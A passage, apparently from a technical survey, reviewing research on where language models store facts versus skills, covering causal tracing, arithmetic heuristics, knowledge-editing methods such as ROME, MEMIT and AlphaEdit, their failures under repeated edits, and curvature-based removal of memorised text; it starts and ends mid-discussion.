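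The drop in the answer's probability from the first run to the second is the total effect. The rise from the second to the third is the indirect effect of the restored result. For a similar prompt about the Space Needle, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" without noise and 0.001 with it, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one result raised the probability to 0.401, its indirect effect would be 0.4.

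Across 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only layer 15's result at the last piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the contributions of MLP layers at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and they used this conclusion to build a method for rewriting single facts.

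Causal tracing measures where information travels during one calculation, which may differ from where the weights store it. For example, an intermediate result at layer 15 may carry information that layer 5 supplied. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by holding the MLP layers in their noisy state during the third run. Restoring results from the lowest layers then no longer helped, so their effect must have depended on the MLP layers further up.

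### Copying from the prompt

The simplest skill that researchers have traced is copying. If a prompt mentions an invented person called Zorvane Quill and later repeats "Zorvane", a language model will probably continue with "Quill", although it can't have learned this name in training. Parts of the model called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

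The small transformers in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) store knowledge in one part and copy with another. A feed-forward matrix, used in place of an MLP layer, stores how likely each word is to follow each other word, and attention does the copying. As the text grew longer, models that represented the distance between words still copied reliably, while models that gave each position a fixed number got worse at copying.

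Some larger skills may also depend on a few attention heads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work in which a small set of heads carried a representation of the task to the position where the model recalled the answer. It also describes work in which researchers separated the relation in a question (such as "is owned by") from its subject and moved it into a different prompt. Arithmetic doesn't fit the division this evidence suggests, in which facts are mostly in MLP layers and skills mostly in attention.

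### How language models do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to produce it. A neuron here corresponds to one key and its value.

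Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in a certain range. None of them can subtract, but their effects add up. If another neuron makes answers ending in 8 more likely, only 158, 168 and 178 are boosted by both, and a third neuron with a slightly different range can distinguish between them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still made the right answer more likely.

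Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest number that fits is 95. The last-digit path uses a component that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5.

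Claude's two paths are compatible with a bag of rules, since many small rules about ranges and last digits could make up both paths. Neither group found the method that schools teach. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single unit, and they warn that models that read digits separately might work differently. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

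When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without such a guide. If so, Claude has a correct written procedure for addition and a separate ability to add in its head. Removing the written procedure might then leave mental addition unharmed, but it would probably make Claude worse at writing out long sums step by step.

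Removing stored associations in general would be riskier. The parts that make 158 more likely after "226 − 68 =" are the same type as those that make "NFL" more likely after "Joe Montana", and work the same way. A method that broadly weakened memories in MLP layers would damage both arithmetic and factual recall. To spare arithmetic, it would have to distinguish a rule that applies to thousands of problems from an association about one person.

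### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

Even for facts alone, knowing where a model stores them is less useful than it seems. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J had learned and used causal tracing to locate each one. Many were strongest outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that the usual editing methods change. The researchers then edited each fact at several layers and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact.

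The tracing results didn't predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by making the right answer less likely, instead of making a wrong one more likely. Tracing was hardly more useful for that. Across all their editing methods and variants of the task, it explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

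Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. Because all the layers add to the same residual stream, a strong enough change in one can override what the others contribute. A developer who tries to remove a fact by editing layer 6 might therefore only suppress it, stopping the model from giving an answer that is still present at layer 18. The result shows that where information is and where to intervene are different questions, but it doesn't show that tracing is wrong about the first.

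A fact's location can also depend on how the model learned it. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned models on invented facts about countries, cities and animals. One set of texts stated each fact outright, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other set only implied it, for example by listing several cities with a colour for each and then giving the colour of Andoria's capital. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning, in percent.

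| Test | Trained on direct statements | Trained on implied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Question asked in reverse | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Combining two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 |

After training on the direct statements, the model could repeat each fact but often couldn't use it, something like what Ryle called "museum-possession". To find where the new knowledge was, Zhang and colleagues reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, a few layers at a time. The model's answers to simple questions depended mostly on the middle layers after training on direct statements, but on the lowest third of the layers after training on implied facts. A developer who cleared the middle layers and tested only with simple questions might therefore remove a memorised sentence but miss a version of the same fact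 that the model can reason with.

### Memorised answers that depend on a skill

Facts and skills could occupy the same layers and still operate independently. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by training small transformers on four-digit addition with wrong answers in 5 percent of the examples. The training data might give 7143 for 3012 + 2473 instead of 5485. A model can produce such a wrong answer only by memorising it.

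The model first learned to add. By step 4,000, it gave the correct answers to nearly all the problems with wrong labels, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers it had memorised. At the end of training, it reproduced these wrong answers almost perfectly and still solved almost all new problems.

The model also still computed the correct sums. Just before the final layer, the researchers could read the correct first digit from the model's intermediate results about 50 percent of the time, and the memorised one about 10 percent of the time. In the final layer, the memorised digit replaced the correct one, and these figures changed to about 0 and 100 percent.

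A second task showed that memorised answers can depend on the skill. The model learned facts about invented people and then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in its training. To work out the correct answer, it first has to identify Adam's mentor. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the intermediate results, the model got worse at answering new questions correctly. It also got worse, though less so, at giving memorised answers, which shouldn't require identifying the mentor.

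The memorised answers seem to depend on the skill more than the skill depends on them. In the finished addition model, the researchers replaced the activity of the MLP neurons with their activity from before the model had memorised anything. Most of the memorised answers disappeared, while accuracy on new problems rose to 100 percent. Damaging the skill, however, also harmed the memorised answers.

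This result is encouraging for unlearning, but two features of the experiment made the task unusually easy. Du and colleagues had a copy of the model that could already add and had not yet memorised the errors. Nobody has an equivalent copy of a large language model, because it learns facts and skills together throughout pretraining. The memorised answers were also exceptions to a rule, so the model could use the rule once they were gone, whereas no rule would let a model work out the year an organisation was founded.

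### A direction between reasoning and recall

Other researchers have looked for a direction in a model's internal activity rather than for particular layers or neurons. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that one direction separates prompts that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. If that direction reflected a real division, researchers might use it to adjust one kind of processing without the other. A later training method treated the direction as a fixed reference point.

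In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction that separates mathematics from trivia in a model's activity stays fixed during further training. Nabi gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions. Subtracting the average activity for trivia from the average for mathematics gave a direction that classified 99.75 percent of the prompts correctly. A classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions did no better. Nabi then examined a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A single direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the original was 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the new direction was still related to the old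 one. However, it was too different to assume that the old one would still work after training.

The separation may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the direction largely distinguishes text that looks like a mathematics problem from text that looks like a trivia question. A classifier given only the words of the prompts, and nothing from inside the model, sorted 96 percent of them correctly. Even a perfect separation would only describe the model's activity while it processes a prompt, and wouldn't show that separate weights produce reasoning and recall.

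### How far location supports a division

The clearest separation of facts from skills comes from networks that researchers designed for it. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers in which one MLP holds all the facts. When the researchers replaced it with an MLP that held different facts, the rest of the network used the new ones with more than 99 percent accuracy. A developer would want this split, in which the lookup skill works on whatever facts are plugged in. But it required four changes to the standard design, including removing the connections that create the residual stream.

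In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in a one-layer transformer. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each subject before any processing, held the facts. The MLP had learned a general procedure for selecting the attribute a question asked for, and with suitable new embeddings it worked on entirely new facts without further training. Both networks separate facts from a skill, but the MLP holds the facts in one and the skill in the other, so the type of component doesn't reliably indicate the type of knowledge it holds.

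Large models show some of the same flexibility. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represents Texas and then Austin. Anthropic's researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer became Sacramento. The second step, finding the state's capital, worked on a state that the first step had not supplied, so it is at least partly independent of the fact that Dallas is in Texas. It still depends on the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California.

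The evidence counts against separate stores for facts and skills in ordinary language models, but it doesn't rule out separating the two. Recall and arithmetic both run through MLP layers, and attention heads both copy text and store facts. Within those parts, facts and skills may still depend on directions different enough for a developer to change one and spare the other, as in the algebra of two facts in one table. Tracing can suggest such directions, but given the results of Hase and colleagues, a developer can only find out whether those directions work by changing the weights and testing both facts and skills.

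## Can single facts be changed without harming skills?

The simplest way to test whether a model's facts can be changed without harming its skills is to change one fact in its weights and see what else changes. Developers want this technique, called knowledge editing, mainly to correct errors and outdated facts without retraining the whole model. Researchers usually test it with false statements, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", because a model is unlikely to produce them unless the edit worked.

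### How ROME rewrites one fact

After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the whole pattern of coefficients inside an MLP layer as a single key. The layer's second table of weights, W, computes an output from this pattern, and ROME treats that output as the value stored under the key.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method first computes a key k for the subject. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after a number of short random texts and averages the patterns at the end of the name. Next it searches for a value v, a list of numbers that would make "Paris" the likely answer if the layer produced it at that position. The search also keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. No weights change until the last step, which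 writes the pair into the table:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Ŵ is the new table, and multiplying it by k gives exactly v. Wk is the value that the old table gives for the Space Needle, so v − Wk is the correction. Λ is that correction divided by a single number. C is a square table that records how strongly the keys for ordinary text use each direction, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The update is called "rank-one" because the added part is one column times one row.

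Any other key q also receives some of the correction, in the proportion (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. Suppose keys had only two numbers, the Space Needle's key was (0.6, 0.8), and C had 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second. A key of (1, 0) would then receive 0.9 percent of the correction, compared with 60 percent if the formula left out C. But a key of (0, 1) would receive 124 percent instead of 80. Including C protects directions that ordinary text uses often, but can increase the change to those it uses rarely. The formula doesn't distinguish facts from skills, so a skill rarely needed for Wikipedia articles, which may include mental arithmetic, could get less protection than a common phrase.

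Meng and colleagues used the editing method ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into the largest version of GPT-2, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still the more likely one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the chosen facts just as reliably but lowered this last score to 40.4 percent. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, the same wrong answer as before the edit.

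### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. The change to one layer's table is

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K now holds the keys of all the new facts, one per column, and R holds their corrections. C again summarises the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. The formula minimises the total error over old and new associations, so it may not store every new fact exactly.

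MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, to keep the change to any one layer small. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. When the researchers inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, its accuracy on them rose from 26.4 to 96.7 percent, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. With ROME, which had to make the same edits one after another, accuracy ended at 21.0 percent on the new facts and 0.9 percent on the unrelated ones.

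Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a stricter form of protection. Let K₀ hold the keys of facts the model should keep. AlphaEdit multiplies every update Δ by a table P that deletes the directions these keys use, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The edited layer therefore gives the same output as before for every key in K₀. In the two-number example, if all the protected keys lay along the first direction, P would remove the part of the update along that direction and keep only the part along the second.

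The guarantee has limits in practice. The researchers estimated K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, and because text leaves hardly any direction completely unused, they treated barely used directions as free. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. But the score for similar subjects, which should have stayed at 89.5 percent, fell to 67.9 percent even with AlphaEdit, so the method evidently left many closely related facts unprotected.

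### Editing under realistic conditions

These success rates depend on an easy test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and then let the models answer freely. Six methods applied to Llama 2 7B had an average success rate of 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent in earlier research. GRACE, at 1.2 percent, and WISE, at 21.6 percent, did much worse than the others, while ROME reached 58.5 percent.

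Most of the gap came from two features of the older tests. They fed the model the correct answer piece by piece, so an error in the first word couldn't spoil the second, and they cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. An edited model might begin correctly with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeat the name over and over, but the cutoff would hide the repetition. With instructions in the prompt, ROME's edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded 78.3 percent of the time when the test cut the answer off at the right length, and 55.6 percent when the model had to stop by itself. Some edits that had counted as successes therefore changed the first few words of an answer without giving the model a fact it could state properly.

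### Consequences that do not follow

A changed fact should also change whatever follows from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of 5,000 edits to test this. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. An edited model should then be able to say

- that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, since the relation holds both ways
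- what Prince's siblings do for a living, including Carminowe
- that Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- that Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name

The edited model should still name Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, and the same mother as before. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models and found that the methods often failed to handle such related facts correctly. Larger models did better. The best results came from leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt.

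Questions that chain several facts together give the clearest numbers. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions such as "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The true answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing. The table shows results for GPT-J in percent. Each question came in three wordings and counted as correct if the model answered at least one of them correctly.

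| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chained question answered | Chained question, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could usually recall every fact in a chain separately, but it seldom combined them, even though the unedited model had answered 40.5 percent of the original questions. Two later results suggest that the decline came from how the edits stored the facts. Damage to the model's skill at combining facts could also explain it, but this seems less likely because each question involved at most four edits.

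ROME writes its correction into one layer, where it takes effect as the model reads the subject's name. A chained question refers to James Watt without naming him, and by the time the model has worked out who is meant, it may be past the layer that holds the new fact. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, a 2026 study of ROME on GPT-J, writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports a similar problem with fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to give, while the second step of a chained question requires it as something to reason about. When the researchers stored new facts in the second form, models combined them more often than they combined facts they had already learned, so the models had not lost the skill of combining facts.

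Teaching new facts through stories also helps. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes training that introduces each new fact in a story and asks the model questions that require reasoning with that fact. The models used the new facts better and scored no lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

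When an edited model misses the consequences of its new fact, we therefore learn little about whether editing harms skills, but a good deal about what the edit changed. Meng and colleagues found that even "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. If a model held each fact in one place, apart from everything else, one change there would alter both statements and the answers to chained questions. ROME usually changes only the answers to one kind of question about one subject. This is strong evidence that an edit can change an answer by itself, but weak evidence that the model stored the fact separately.

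### Damage from repeated edits

Harm to general ability bears more directly on whether facts and skills can be separated. One edit usually does little harm, but the harm adds up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated ROME and MEMIT edits first made GPT-J gradually lose earlier edits and other facts, then caused a sudden collapse. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. Under realistic conditions, only 9.3 percent of the edits still worked on average across all methods, and 40.5 percent did with the best method, a form of fine-tuning.

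AlphaEdit delays the damage. Fang and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B kept its original scores on six language tasks through 3,000 edits, while other methods brought those scores close to zero after 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that AlphaEdit preserved performance through 3,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Performance deteriorated from about 5,000 edits on, and by the end Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. The model also became worse at distinguishing harmful requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that sound alarming.

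MMLU is largely a closed-book test, so a lower score might reflect lost facts. But the model's score on BoolQ, a yes/no reading comprehension test, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Guessing would usually score much higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Such general damage would lower every score whether or not facts and skills were separate. Suresh and Hariharan also saw incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published software caused it.

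AlphaEdit's protection also depends on the model's design. It failed from the start on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output, whereas the method's calculations assume that the output goes straight into the residual stream.

How researchers apply edits seems to matter more than how many facts they change. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 edits in sequence, with sharp drops in edit success and in scores on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. Making 10,000 edits at once still worked. AlphaEdit may have lasted longer in Suresh and Hariharan's experiments because they made edits in batches of 100. If skills depended on the replaced facts, replacing 10,000 at once should have done as much harm as replacing them one after another.

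Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation. A table of weights amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and a model's general abilities depend heavily on the most amplified directions. Repeated edits gradually disturb those directions. When the researchers prevented edits from changing them, models largely kept their abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits. Facts and skills share the same tables, but editing can apparently change thousands of facts without disturbing much else. However, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several methods that change the weights and found that every one declined in the long run.

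Standard tests can miss the harm that editing does to skills. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing, although the edits still had a 100 percent success rate and unrelated facts seemed unaffected. A gentler kind of fine-tuning left MMLU unchanged to four decimal places, but it altered how the model weighed its own memory against a document in the prompt. On facts that no edit had touched, the strength of the model's preference for its remembered answer over the document's varied 36 percent less from fact to fact than before. The model had partly lost the skill of distinguishing cases where it should trust the document from cases where it shouldn't.

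One way to avoid these problems is to give a model a separate memory. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method for editing a model that has, in addition to its ordinary layers, stored lists of numbers that it looks up for short sequences of words. The method changes only these lists, and after 5,000 edits the model kept more than 96 percent of its average score on six general tasks. But even this memory holds more than isolated facts. Changing the lists that the model uses most often affects unrelated tasks, so the method has to limit those changes.

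All of these edits leave a model with about as many facts as it had before, although some are now false. They can't show whether its skills would survive if it had far fewer.

### Editing procedures and judgements

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle, located in, Seattle". ROME needs this form because it computes its key from the subject's name. The rule for carrying in multiplication applies to any pair of numbers, so it has no subject whose name ROME could use. A model that multiplies with a "bag of heuristics" may not contain the rule at all. Meng and colleagues wrote that they had not investigated logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

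*CounterMoral* (2026) extends editing to moral judgements. For ROME, the researchers took the key from the last word of the phrase describing an action, instead of from a subject's name. Moral judgements differ from encyclopedic facts, but a judgement about one described action is still a single answer. Editing a procedure would mean changing what a model does in new cases, such as making it round every sum down to the nearest ten, and then checking that it still knew its facts. A successful edit to the sentence "Multiply the units first" would change only how the model describes the procedure.

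### Editing as a form of unlearning

Editing can also make a model withhold a fact, by replacing the answer with a refusal. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with methods designed for unlearning. They used 217 questions about the real world, with 40 in the forget set, and measured the share of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's reply. Llama 2 7B scored 0.82 before unlearning. Ideally, its score would fall to 0 on the forget set and stay high on the retain set.

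| Method | Forget set | Forget set, reworded | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training away from the old answers) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference (the same, plus training on the retain set) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent and ROME ruined the model. AlphaEdit gave the best balance, and it did almost as well when the researchers reworded the questions. In a test with 80 facts, the researchers gave each group of five questions a single refusal, which reduced the number of edits to 16. ROME and MEMIT then did nearly as well as AlphaEdit. This agrees with other evidence that much of the damage comes from the number of updates and how they are made.

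Results were worse for facts about invented contracts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. AlphaEdit lowered the score on the 20 facts to be forgotten from 1.00 to 0.05, but the score on the facts to be kept also fell, to 0.25. These facts all came from similar contracts, so their keys may have overlapped heavily. The retain sets contained only other facts, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model had kept its skills.

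A refusal doesn't mean the fact is gone, either. WISE is designed to suppress facts, not erase them. It stores its edits in an added memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, so they still hold whatever they held about a forgotten fact. AlphaEdit does change the original weights, but only so that they produce a different answer. After AlphaEdit had supposedly removed the name of the author of *Pride and Prejudice* from one model, the model answered "204 years ago" when asked who wrote the book. The reply doesn't contain the name, but a relearning test would be needed to find out whether the weights still contain it.

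## What survives when many stored facts are removed at once?

To find out whether a model's skills survive the loss of many facts, researchers have to remove facts in bulk, rather than replace them, and test what is left. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop a model from reciting passages it had memorised word for word. Their method also weakened the model's recall of facts and its arithmetic, but left its logical reasoning almost intact.

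### Why rarely used directions look flat

The method relies on the curvature of the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a text. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. Moving a trained model's weights in some direction means changing many of them at once in fixed proportions. If a small move raises the loss steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction. If the loss hardly changes, the direction is flat, and the model can predict at least that text without it.

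For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because the model can recite the passage only if certain weights have almost exactly the right values. But different passages depend on different directions, whereas a skill like grammar uses the same directions for nearly every text. Suppose a shared direction has a curvature of 2 for each of 1,000 passages, while another direction has a curvature of 500 for one passage and 0 for the other 999. The average curvature is 2 for the shared direction and 0.5 for the other. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised text to depend on directions with low average curvature, even if their curvature is very high for one passage.

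### How the edit chooses what to keep

A full record of the curvature would need an entry for every pair of weights, which is impractical for a large model. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which summarises the curvature for a table of weights W in two much smaller tables. One of them, A, records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the input to W. The other, G, records how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction in the output. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million pieces of text, and then rewrote W as

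W = U_G C U_Aᵀ

The columns of U_A are the input directions, and those of U_G are the output directions. The entry in row i and column j of C is how strongly W maps input direction j to output direction i. (In the editing formulas, C played the role that A plays here.) No information is lost at this stage, because multiplying the three matrices gives W again.

Each entry of C has a score, λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ is how sensitive the predictions are to output direction i and μⱼ is how strongly text uses input direction j. The method keeps entries in order of score, highest first, until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total. It then sets the other entries to zero and multiplies the tables together. For example, if the values of λ were 9 and 1 and the values of μ were 4 and 1, the scores would be 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. To keep at least 60 percent of the total, the method would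 need only the entry with a score of 36 and would set the other three to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this 60 percent rule to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They changed two of the three MLP weight tables in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 and left the rest of the model unchanged. They did not give the method a list of facts or passages to remove.

### What the edited model could still do

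Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9 percent of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards, it could continue 3.4 percent. It also recited only 16.1 percent of a set of famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose their settings. The table shows how the edit affected other abilities, with one example test for each.

| Kind of test | Share of original performance kept | Example | Score before | Score after |
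|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | Quiz questions with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | PopQA, questions about people and things | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Memorised text | 3–16% | Training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |

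Except for the mathematics results, this is what we would expect if facts and reasoning were separable. But the model kept most of its facts, and still scored 64.8 on the quiz questions without the Wikipedia page, down from 78.0. The experiment shows that logical reasoning can survive the loss of roughly a seventh to a quarter of closed-book performance, but it doesn't show whether reasoning would survive the loss of nearly everything the model knows.

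Across 26 kinds of fact, the model's accuracy fell far more on rare facts than on common ones. It changed by only a few points for the most common kinds, such as the largest city in a country or the lead singer of a band. For the least common kinds, such as the chief executive of a company, it fell by 78 percent relative to the original. The ranking by frequency is approximate, because the researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The pattern still fits the theory, since a fact that appears in many texts contributes to the average curvature many times. The edited model also kept some memorised text, and could still continue the opening of the United States Constitution word for word.

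### The sheep problem

One GSM8K problem shows how narrow the damage to mathematics could be. The task is to find the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original model and the edited one calculated that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 sheep and Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, then wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total of 260, but the edited model gave 220.

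The edited model related the quantities correctly, used the right operations in the right order and got both multiplications right. Its only mistake was in the final addition. This is like the person doing long multiplication who gets 374 instead of 376 because one entry in their memorised times table is wrong.

One example is weak evidence, but other scores support it. The model's score fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent on a test of multi-step arithmetic, and from 23.4 to 15.8 percent on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Its score on the computer science part of MMLU-Pro stayed at about 26 percent.

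The apparent gain in logic, from 76.4 to 81.2 percent, is good evidence that the edit did not harm this skill, but poor evidence that it improved the model's reasoning. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the gain with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "True" and the edited model answered "False", but the edited model's working was no better. It grouped the expression wrongly and evaluated "False or not True" as true, then reached the right answer because anything joined to "and False" is false.

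### Is arithmetic a fact or a skill?

Arithmetic is a skill by the usual test, because someone who has it can do sums they have never seen. Yet the edit harmed arithmetic at least as much as it harmed factual recall. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many of the sums, or that it may calculate new sums using directions that hardly anything else uses.

The second explanation fits the evidence that models add and subtract by combining many narrow rules about ranges and digits. The answer 220 has the right hundreds digit and the right last digit, as one might expect if a few of those rules were lost and others survived. That is a guess from one wrong answer, though, and the researchers warn that rarely used directions could hold precise, sophisticated mechanisms instead of narrow rules.

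An open-book arithmetic test would help decide between the explanations. A tester could give the edited model a table of single-digit sums and ask it to write out its work for each column. If its scores recovered, that would show the model had lost stored sums but kept the procedure for addition.

Curvature separates what a model uses often from what it uses rarely, which is not the same as separating facts from skills. The edit tends to spare facts such as the largest city in France because they come up in so many texts, but it damaged the model's ability to add three numbers because most text contains no sums. The two divisions often agree, since most facts in an encyclopedia are rare and the most basic kinds of reasoning are common. But this kind of edit might well destroy a specialised skill that only a few training documents call for, along with the facts.

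### Is closed-book recall simply more fragile?

Recall might simply be the first thing to fail under any damage. The quiz questions test this fairly well, because the original scores with and without the Wikipedia page were almost equal, at 76.0 and 78.0. Merullo and colleagues also tried an older method, BalancedSubnet, which deletes individual weights. It needs a list of memorised passages and searches for weights whose removal makes the model fail on those passages while still predicting other text well. The two methods did similar general harm, measured by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

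| Measure | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
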